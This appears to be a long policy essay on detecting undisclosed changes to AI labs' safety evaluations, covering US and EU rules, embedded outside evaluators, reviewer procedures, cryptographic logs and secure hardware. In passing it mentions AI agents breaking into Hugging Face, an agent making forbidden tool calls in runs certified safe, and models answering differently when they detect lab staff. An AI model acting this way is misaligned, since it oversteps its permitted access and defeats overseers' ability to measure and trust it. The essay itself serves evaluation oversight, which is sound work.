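The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have addressed the problem more directly by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Labs would have had to record their prompts, grader and rubric, and anyone with the records for two releases could have found how the tests differed.

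Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that replaced much of the bill with language modelled on SB 53. The law is stricter than California's on incident reporting and penalties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where SB 53 normally gives them 15 days, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But its provisions on frameworks and transparency reports follow California's, so they also require developers to disclose changes to a framework but not necessarily changes to a grader.

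### The European Union

The EU's rules come closest to covering changes in how labs test for safety. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a company sends a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on the market. The report describes the evaluations and their results, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reader can compare the samples with the verdicts. Five or ten samples won't reveal a small change in grading, but they might reveal that partial answers now pass.

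The company must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for ten years and hand it over on request. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary lab would follow the chapter, with sections on record-keeping, updates to model reports and a changelog for the framework.

A company has to update a Model Report when something materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. Discovering that an old grader had missed half the dangerous answers would clearly qualify. A routine change of grader between two models probably wouldn't, because the old report still accurately describes the old test. The next model's report would describe the new grader, but the Code doesn't require the company to estimate how much the change moved the score. The AI Office holds both reports and could work out that something had changed. The public usually can't,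 because companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

Under the Code, a company doesn't need independent external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can support that claim partly by comparing the two models' scores. If a change in the harness, rather than in the model, lowered the new model's score on a test of dangerous capability, the lower score could help exempt the model from external evaluation.

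The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California.

| Rule | A changed framework | A changed grader, rubric or filter | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
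|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish within 30 days, with a justification, if material | Only through the framework or the ban on misleading statements | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Probably similar to SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code and AI Act | Send the AI Office the new version, with a changelog | Describe the new method in the next Model Report, with no estimate of its effect | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

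### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The Accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies and the administration have since agreed on some, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

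By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have only a roadmap to audit against. The companies will write the standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

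None of the five dated commitments mentions evaluations or changes to them. They also don't specify what an auditor may see, who is qualified to be one, who pays, or how much of the result the public will see. A company could meet the January deadline by adopting change control for its safety tests, with version numbers, named approvers and bridge studies, or by adopting standards that cover only cybersecurity and staff access. The agreement is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for missing a deadline.

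Audits may become compulsory. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to require them.

### Who gets inside the labs

For now, most outside checking depends on what each lab agrees to. Anthropic has agreed to the most. Six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR now work in its offices, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied their equipment and can still require some redactions.

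Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's part involves the most money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

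Evaluators placed inside a company can follow its decisions as staff make them and question the people involved. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. Its announcement doesn't list changes to the tests among the things they will check.

METR's terms with Anthropic have varied a good deal even within 2026.

| METR's work | Main material | Anthropic's control over the text |
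|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research (May) | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit |
| Review of the August report on misalignment (October) | The internal report only | Could redact or veto; did neither |
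| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November) | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

The Mythos 5.1 evaluation, by METR (2026), illustrates how access to results differs from access to methods. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, far more than METR could have run in ten working days, so METR relied on Anthropic's own tests for much of its evidence. A fault in the harness behind one of those tests could have carried over into METR's assessment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less material to work with for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

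OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025.

Readers saw almost all of the GPT-5 evaluation. Sato of METR said the redactions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions. In the same discussion, Sato agreed with a reader that METR itself should have specified which version of GPT-5 it tested.

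### A review that examined a change of method

METR's May 2026 review is the best example of an outsider examining a lab's change of method. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, so the company relied on its survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how Anthropic reached that figure. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven employees chose the lowest option, "unlikely". Anthropic then asked the five who had chosen other options what they had meant. It concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

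Four of the five then gave an answer below the threshold. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. So the number of employees who thought the model fell short rose from 11 of 16 to 15 after the follow-up, and to 16 in the published summary.

Anthropic had already disclosed in its system card that five people first answered differently, but the missing answer came out only in METR's correspondence with the company. In its original review, METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue, and Anthropic was expected to correct its report.

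The follow-up was reasonable in itself, because people do misread survey questions. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. However, Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up was far more likely to lower the apparent risk than to raise it.

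METR had deeper objections to the survey as a replacement for tests:

- The lowest option covered every probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether stronger safeguards applied, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
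- People judge AI's effect on their own work badly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

The sample of 16 was also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from such employees and all 16 had agreed, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

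METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not establish the claim. This distinction matters because a reader who saw only the agreement would have rated the survey more highly than METR did.

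METR also handled the correction well. It published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see both the error and the correction. METR had done the same in March, when it reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). By contrast, when OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, it removed the originals.

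The review was slow, though. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic its final versions on April 27 and published on May 8, three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. An outside check this slow can improve the next survey but can't inform the decision to release the model it reviews.

### A factor of two

A second case is the wording of a result near a cut-off. Anthropic said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the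 confidential version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

Both versions are compatible with a best estimate slightly below two, but a reader of the public version would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

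The public learned of this disagreement over a threshold only because an outsider had read both versions. The terms let METR publish a conclusion less favourable than Anthropic's, but they were less helpful to anyone who wanted to check METR's reasoning. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

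### Who pays, and what the public sees

Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic has said pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A harsh assessment could therefore put Accenture's fees at risk and cast doubt on a product it uses heavily. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to legal standards that AI evaluators don't yet have.

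METR's position is stronger. It is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. In August 2026, it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. It was not paid for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. But it still depends on the labs' goodwill, because it accepts free access to their models and can't review their internal work without an invitation.

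Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported further objections in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", meaning evaluators who share an office with the staff will come to see things as they do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to Amodei's plan to let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. Amodei had promised that the company would not remove a finding for being unfavourable. November's assessment is consistent with that promise, but it also supports the critics' worry about how much a company can withhold for commercial reasons.

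Chiodo also doubts that documents are enough. He thinks auditors who receive a million documents are no better off than auditors who receive none, and that they most need access to people. This seems partly right for changes of method. A version history can show when somebody replaced a rubric, but the quickest way to learn why is to ask. The miscounted survey answer, for example, came to light through correspondence. But memories are unreliable and staff leave, so auditors need the version history as well.

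*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the more general objection in its title. An evaluator's badge and desk show that a company let them in, but not what they examined, whether their methods were sound or whether their conclusion followed. Likewise, if a lab lists its outside evaluators in a system card without saying which test versions they saw, readers can't tell what those evaluators checked or how well they checked it.

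Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that labs' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views and judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

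Suppose METR examined the invented lab's new rubric and reported only that it had changed and that the effect was acceptable. Readers would have to trust METR's judgment of what is acceptable. If METR also reported that the same chatbot scored 96.0% under the old rubric and 97.5% under the new one, a customer comparing two models one point apart could see that the rubric change had a larger effect than the gap between them. Publishing these scores would reveal no prompts and help no competitor, so a lab would have little reason to redact them. The effect of a test change on scores may be among the easier kinds of evidence to publish in full.

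Even METR, Cotra's employer, can't always publish everything. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated and published a long appendix on its methods, but left out the prompts and code it had used for the analysis. Cotra considers this a reasonable compromise, and it probably is, but a language model given different prompts might have classified some of the agents' behaviour differently.

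Who runs a test can also affect the result. Krywko reports a study by Transluce, a nonprofit lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab's employee. If a lab moved a test from its own staff to outside evaluators, and the model could distinguish between them, part of any change in the score would be an instrument effect, caused by the switch in evaluators rather than a change in the model.

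### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals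 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI could have had a genuine rule about confidential information, and the researchers could have broken it while doing work they believed the company wanted. Deciding between the accounts would require the messages to METR, the policy at the time, and information on how OpenAI treated similar breaches unrelated to safety, none of which is public.

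Whichever account is right, the case may affect what evaluators learn. A researcher who notices that a new grader passes more harmful replies might tell METR if the rules plainly allow it, but may say nothing if the rules are unclear and three colleagues have just lost their jobs. A lab could reduce this problem by listing the facts about its tests that staff may share with a named evaluator, including changes of method.

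SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety or a violation of the act, as Latham & Watkins explains. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. Before the bill passed, lawmakers removed protection for contractors, who write many of the prompts and check many of the grades. Replacing a grader without telling anyone doesn't in itself violate SB 53, so an employee who reported it would be protected only if they had reason to believe that it created a substantial danger or made a public statement misleading.

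## What records would a reviewer need to detect an undisclosed change?

An employee's tip can show a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still needs records to establish what changed and by how much. Liu could use the public archives of two leaderboards, but AI labs keep most such records private, so a reviewer depends on what a lab has chosen to save.

### The records and what each would expose

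| Record | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the test set, with a reason for every item added or removed | Prompts that left the test because the new model failed them |
| Versions of the grader model, its instructions and the rubric | A more lenient grader, or a rubric that now passes partial answers |
| Harness code and settings | New tools, time limits, numbers of attempts or rules for handling errors |
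| Raw transcripts, including tool calls | Harmful actions that don't appear in the model's final reply |
| A list of all runs, including unreported ones | A lab that tried several methods and published the best result |
| The share of runs that reached the grader | Crashed or skipped runs that count as passes or failures |
| Threshold decisions, with dates and approvers | A cut-off that moved after the score came in |

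A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and with a sound method it is practically impossible to construct a second file with the same one. A single hash for the whole test set shows only that something in it changed. If the lab also hashes each prompt separately, a reviewer can count the prompts that entered and left, and match each one to a stated reason. (The lab should add a random string to each prompt first. Otherwise anyone who guessed a prompt could hash the guess and confirm it.)

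In the invented stalking test, the 100 prompts that were dropped as ambiguous after a review contained 20 of the chatbot's 40 failures. Dropping 100 of the 1,000 prompts at random would have removed about four failures. A reviewer who matched the hashes to the results would notice this difference quickly. There might still be an innocent explanation, because graders probably misjudge replies to ambiguous prompts more often.

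Transcripts need to include what a model did as well as what it wrote. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reanalysed the public records of a tool-safety test and found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 20.6% of the responses that the test had certified as safe. Liu adds that each recorded action should have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it.

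Unreported runs matter because the best of many scores usually overstates a model's performance. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a frontier lab that tested 27 private model variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

The share of runs that were graded is the easiest of these records to publish. Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs crash and the grader fails 40 of the other 940. The safety score is 96.0% if crashes count as passes, 95.7% if the lab leaves them out, and 90.0% if they count as failures. In the 50 code repositories that Masters and colleagues audited, the most common practice was to drop failed runs without showing how many. Liu suggests that a leaderboard entry reading "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped readers from drawing the wrong conclusion about the general-purpose agent.

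### A log entry for a new grader

Suppose the lab behind the stalking test now has to replace its grader. Chatbot A scored 95.0% and Chatbot B scored 97.5% under the current rubric, and the lab is about to test Chatbot C. Its log entry might read as follows. (All details are invented.)

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Stalking test, version 5 to version 6. New grader model. Prompts, rubric, grader instructions and harness unchanged. |
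| Graders | Old: Grader 2.1, snapshot of 3 March 2026. New: Grader 3.0, snapshot of 12 September 2026. |
| Reason | The provider will withdraw Grader 2.1 on 30 November. |
| Proposed | 5 October 2026, by the evaluation team. |
| Results seen by then | Chatbots A and B under Grader 2.1. None for Chatbot C, whose first run is due on 2 November. |
| Alternatives tried | Grader 2.8 on the same replies: 94.6% for A, 97.2% for B. Rejected because the provider will withdraw it in January. |
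| Effect on 1,000 stored replies per chatbot | A: 95.0% to 95.7%. B: 97.5% to 98.0%. |
| Disagreements | 30 of 2,000 replies. Two people who could not see which grader had flagged a reply sided with Grader 3.0 on 21 of them. |
| Known fault | Grader 3.0 missed six harmful replies that Grader 2.1 had caught. |
| Ungraded replies | None. |
| Approved | 12 October 2026, by the head of audit, who has no role in releases. |
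| Notice to readers | Scores from versions 5 and 6 are not comparable. The next system card will give both for A and B. |
| Hashes | Prompts 7be1…, replies 04ac…, old verdicts e93d…, new verdicts 51f8…. Lodged with an outside timestamp service on 12 October. |

The entry would take perhaps an hour to write once the re-grading was done. The line on results seen helps a reviewer judge whether the lab chose the grader to flatter Chatbot C. The line on alternatives shows that the lab had another option, under which both chatbots would have scored about a point lower. A reviewer should ask about that choice even though the stated reason is good.

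The entry also has a gap because people checked only the replies on which the graders disagreed. They would have missed any harmful reply that both graders passed.

*Rewarding Success as Risk* kept a log of this kind for its audit of the robot leaderboard. The researchers froze their analysis plan before collecting the main data. Each time they changed the plan, they issued a new version that stated what they had already seen and why they were making the change. One version replaced human annotators with two AI models, a decision the log attributes to the study lead. Another was written after earlier results were known, so the log labels it "post hoc". The researchers weakened their headline claim as a result of that version. The log also lists tests that failed or were inconclusive.

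### The reviewer's procedure

A reviewer with access to these records could check two successive releases in six steps.

1. Compare versions. For each test in both system cards, the reviewer puts the hashes of the prompts, grader, rubric and harness side by side, along with the threshold. If something differs and the log has no entry for it, the lab made a change without recording it. If the log has an entry but the system card has no note, the lab recorded the change but didn't disclose it.

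2. Recompute the published figure. The reviewer starts from the transcripts and verdicts and writes new code, because running the lab's code again would repeat any error in it. Mismatches show where to look. When Liu replayed the actions stored in one leaderboard's archive, the results matched the recorded verdicts in only 70% of the records examined. After Liu removed actions that the grader had inserted, the match rose to 92%.

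3. Re-grade a random sample both ways. The reviewer draws the sample, and does so after the lab has lodged a hash of the full set, so that the lab can't swap transcripts. The sample has to include replies that the lab's grader passed. (About 780 replies were enough to detect the two-point shift in the earlier example.) People who can't see which grader gave which verdict then judge the disagreements.

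4. Look for missing runs. The reviewer compares the list of runs with records that the lab keeps for other purposes, such as job schedules and bills. The log entry above accounts for 4,000 calls to the two candidate graders. If the provider billed the lab for 9,000, the other 5,000 could be five more passes over a set of 1,000 replies. They could also be retries after network errors.

5. Put events in order. The reviewer compares the date of the decision with the date of the new model's first run under any version of the test. A decision made after the results came in is not proof of bad faith, since many bugs only become visible in results. But the reviewer should then ask for the new model's score under the old method.

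6. Question the staff. The reviewer takes any unexplained difference to the people who made the change, then reports its size along with their explanation.

Outsiders can do much less, but arithmetic sometimes helps. *Rewarding Success as Risk* used a version of the GRIM test, which checks whether a published average is possible given the number of items. On a 60-question test with one attempt per question and no partial credit, a model can score 78.3% (47 correct) or 80.0% (48 correct) but nothing in between. OpenAI reported 79.2% for GPT-6 Sol on its tacit-knowledge test of laboratory skills, so it probably averaged several attempts, gave partial credit or used a different number of questions, all of which are ordinary practices. But Astra's scores on that test correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so a reader could reasonably ask whether OpenAI tested both models in the same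 way.

### Making the log hard to rewrite

A lab controls its own log and could edit an entry months later. To make such edits detectable, it can send an outside party a hash of each entry on the day it writes the entry. The outsider learns nothing about the contents but can later confirm that the entry existed on that date and hasn't changed. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, a lab that altered one entry would have to alter every later entry too, and the latest hash would no longer match the outsider's copy.

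A lab could still cheat by filing ten different plans and later revealing only the most convenient one. A public register that numbers every submission would prevent this, because readers would see all ten.

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not what its author knew at the time. Staff could see a bad result on 4 October and submit a plan on 5 October as if they had written it before the test. The lab therefore needs to timestamp the start of each run as well.

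Secure hardware can provide evidence about the run itself, and Trask and colleagues describe how. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The lab and the evaluator each check the list against the software they agreed to use. They send in the model and the prompts only after this check, and the chip keeps both encrypted in memory. Most of the software is open source, and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, so third parties can confirm what each hash refers to.

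*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial of this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The testers were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

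The Google pilot was designed to keep secrets, which could make a later review harder. The secure machine sends the evaluator aggregate results and then shuts down, so nobody can re-grade the transcripts unless somebody also saves them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design better suited to detecting changes. The secure machine signs a statement linking hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset to the result, and posts it in a public log. If the lab put a new rubric in the test code, the hash would differ, and anyone could see that something had changed without seeing the rubric. Customers could also verify that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

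The prototype ran a compressed version of a small Llama model at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Trask and colleagues, who used such a processor, cite a figure of less than 5% extra computing.

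### What these methods cannot prove

Hashes and timestamps can show that a lab used the same rubric throughout, but not whether the rubric is sound. For example, a stalking rubric might pass replies that explain how to track a phone. Someone who understands stalking has to read the rubric to catch a flaw like that.

Secure hardware also can't show that a log is complete. It can prove that a run took place as described, but the lab may have tried 20 versions of the test on ordinary machines before choosing one for the official run. Requiring labs to register each run before starting it would help, as would checking their computing bills. A lab could still hide a run by using machines the reviewer doesn't know about.

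Records can also be authentic but wrong. If the leaderboard maintainers had hashed their archives on the first day, a reviewer could have confirmed that the files were unchanged, but the files would still have attributed the grader's actions to the agent.

Using secure hardware also requires trusting its manufacturer, partly because the lowest layers of its software are closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. In the pilot, Google supplied both the cloud and the model, so the testers relied heavily on the chip makers' independence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. This increases confidence in the result but protects secrets less, because a flaw in any one maker's chips could leak the data.

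### Proposals for reporting changes

The Evaluation Cards proposed by Reuel and colleagues gather what developers and others have published about a result into one record. They flag missing settings and warn when two scores came from different set-ups. The warnings need results to compare, but for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined, only one party had reported results. The cards also leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. If a lab changed its grader and never published the change, the cards would show at most an unexplained difference between scores.

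*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each model, covering its benchmarks, metrics, prompting methods, safety results and outside assessments. The format has no field for the grader's version or for past changes. One example card gives a safety score of 80.6 but lists the metric as "N.A", which shows that a card can add little when the developer's own report lacks detail. The paper's most useful idea for a reviewer is a formal way to challenge a claim. The developer would name a team to respond, publish deadlines, and correct its report or test further if the complaint was valid.

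The rollout cards of Masters and colleagues contain the raw record of each run, the versioned scoring rule, and a "drops manifest" that lists what the score left out. Anyone with access to these records can rescore the runs under another rule. Masters and colleagues did this with stored benchmark outputs and found that changing only the rule moved scores by up to 20.9 points.

*Rewarding Success as Risk* recommends evaluator version cards, which state the exact version of the grading code and the simulator, how each run starts, and the random seeds. If every leaderboard entry had included a card, the audit's search for numerical fingerprints would have been unnecessary. For a chatbot test, the card would also need to state the grader model and rubric. The audit also recommends repeating its motionless-robot test after every change to the evaluator. A lab could run each new grader on a fixed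 set of plainly harmless replies, where every flag would be a false alarm.

Liu proposes that whenever maintainers re-score old runs, they name the grading version and publish the scores before and after, along with the tasks that changed. The software would stop with an error if too many replayed actions gave different results from the original run. Liu also wants known errors listed in a file inside the dataset, because people who have already downloaded the data won't see a notice on a web page.

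The most ambitious proposal is to let the public replay the tests behind a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a report that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes three steps in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). First, the lab would put a hash of each deployed model in the model's name and run the model with software that always gives the same output for the same input. Second, it would record the system card's tests on secure hardware, with complete transcripts. Third, it would place an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit to a schedule for releasing it, for example once public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. After the release, anyone could rerun the tests and compare the transcripts.

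| Proposal | Would it show a new grader? | Would it show the effect on scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Only if the lab publishes the version | Only if somebody publishes two scores |
| EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | No | No |
| Rollout cards (Masters and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, after re-scoring |
| Evaluator version cards (*Rewarding Success as Risk*) | Yes, with added fields | No |
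| Re-grade differences (Liu) | Yes | Yes |
| Replayable safety cases (Tang) | Only if the record includes the grader | Possibly, after re-grading |

Tang's plan is the only one that would eventually let outsiders rerun a lab's tests on the original model. But it could take years, and few labs are likely to promise to release a model's weights. Tang suggests that until the release, labs could prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output. Schnabl and colleagues describe that method as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. Tang also doesn't mention graders or rubrics in the post.

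Evaluator version cards and re-grade differences give reviewers the most help in detecting instrument effects for the least effort. A lab could add both to its next system card without new technology. But the lab does the re-grading itself, so an outsider still has to check a sample.

### Trials, medical devices and company accounts

Clinical trials have the closest equivalent to these records, and their history suggests that records alone achieve little. Researchers must register in advance the outcomes they will use to judge a treatment, such as deaths within a year. If they switch outcomes after seeing the data, a useless drug can appear to work. Public registers keep old versions of each entry, so anyone can compare the plan with the published paper.

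*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found undisclosed discrepancies in 58. The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes.

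The team counted a change as correct reporting if the authors had declared it, whatever their reason. The same rule would suit safety tests, because a reviewer can check whether a lab disclosed a new grader without judging whether the grader was better. The team also followed the rule itself, disclosing that it had added two outcomes late in the project.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Discrepancies found through a public register of AI safety tests could also go uncorrected if nobody had the power to require corrections. Checking was also slow, at one to seven hours per trial. At that rate, a system card with 40 tests would take 40 to 280 hours, so a reviewer would probably have to check a sample.

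US medical device rules let companies and their regulator agree on changes in advance. A company that sells an AI-based device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what standard the updated device must meet, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

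A lab could write a similar plan for its tests. For example, it might commit to replacing a grader only if the new one agrees with human reviewers at least as often as the old one on a fixed set of 500 replies, and to publishing scores from both graders. The lab would then have set its standard before seeing the new model's results. Such a plan can't cover changes the lab didn't foresee, and no agency currently approves such plans for AI safety tests.

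To keep figures comparable between years, the international accounting standard IAS 8 normally requires a company that chooses a new accounting policy to restate the previous year's figures as if it had always used that policy. The company must also explain why it made the change and give the size of the adjustment to each affected line. If restating is impracticable, it must say why. In the United States, the auditor of a listed company must also state in a letter whether a voluntary change is preferable in the circumstances.

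If the accounting rule applied to system cards, a lab would have to report the older model's score under both methods, the difference between the scores, and the reason for the change. A phrase like "routine evaluation updates" would not be enough. The comparison is limited because accountants choose among policies that an outside body permits, whereas a lab writes its own rubrics.

### Objections

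Labs have good reason not to publish their prompts, but only the reviewer needs to read them. The reviewer can do so on the lab's own machines, and the lab can publish just hashes and effect sizes. Leaks are a bigger worry for outside evaluators, who normally have to send their prompts to the lab whose model they are testing. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and their secure hardware is meant to prevent such leaks.

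Transcripts of biology and cyber tests may contain dangerous instructions. Masters and colleagues' scheme lets a publisher label a record as complete, redacted, restricted or reduced to basic facts, and state what is missing and why. If the lab also publishes a hash of the complete file, a reviewer with clearance can later confirm that the file they receive is the one the lab hashed. Ordinary readers still can't re-grade the withheld material, so for the most dangerous tests they would have to rely on a few people, perhaps at government institutes.

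Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a change log, though it is a strong reason to withhold a model's weights. Whether to publish grading instructions is harder to decide, because developers could use them to train models to satisfy the grader. Trask and colleagues describe software that lets either side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. This restriction prevents leaks, but it doesn't help a reviewer judge whether the hidden grading code is fair.

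Keeping records takes modest resources. If each of the roughly 50,000 coding tasks that OpenAI replays produced a megabyte of text, the records would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Liu's search for faults in two leaderboards took a few days. The robot audit used 63 hours of processor time in total.

Staff time is the larger expense, especially for test sets that change every week. A lab could log small edits automatically, with a hash and a one-line reason. It could write full entries only for changes that shift a score by more than a set amount and for changes to any test that affects a decision about safeguards.

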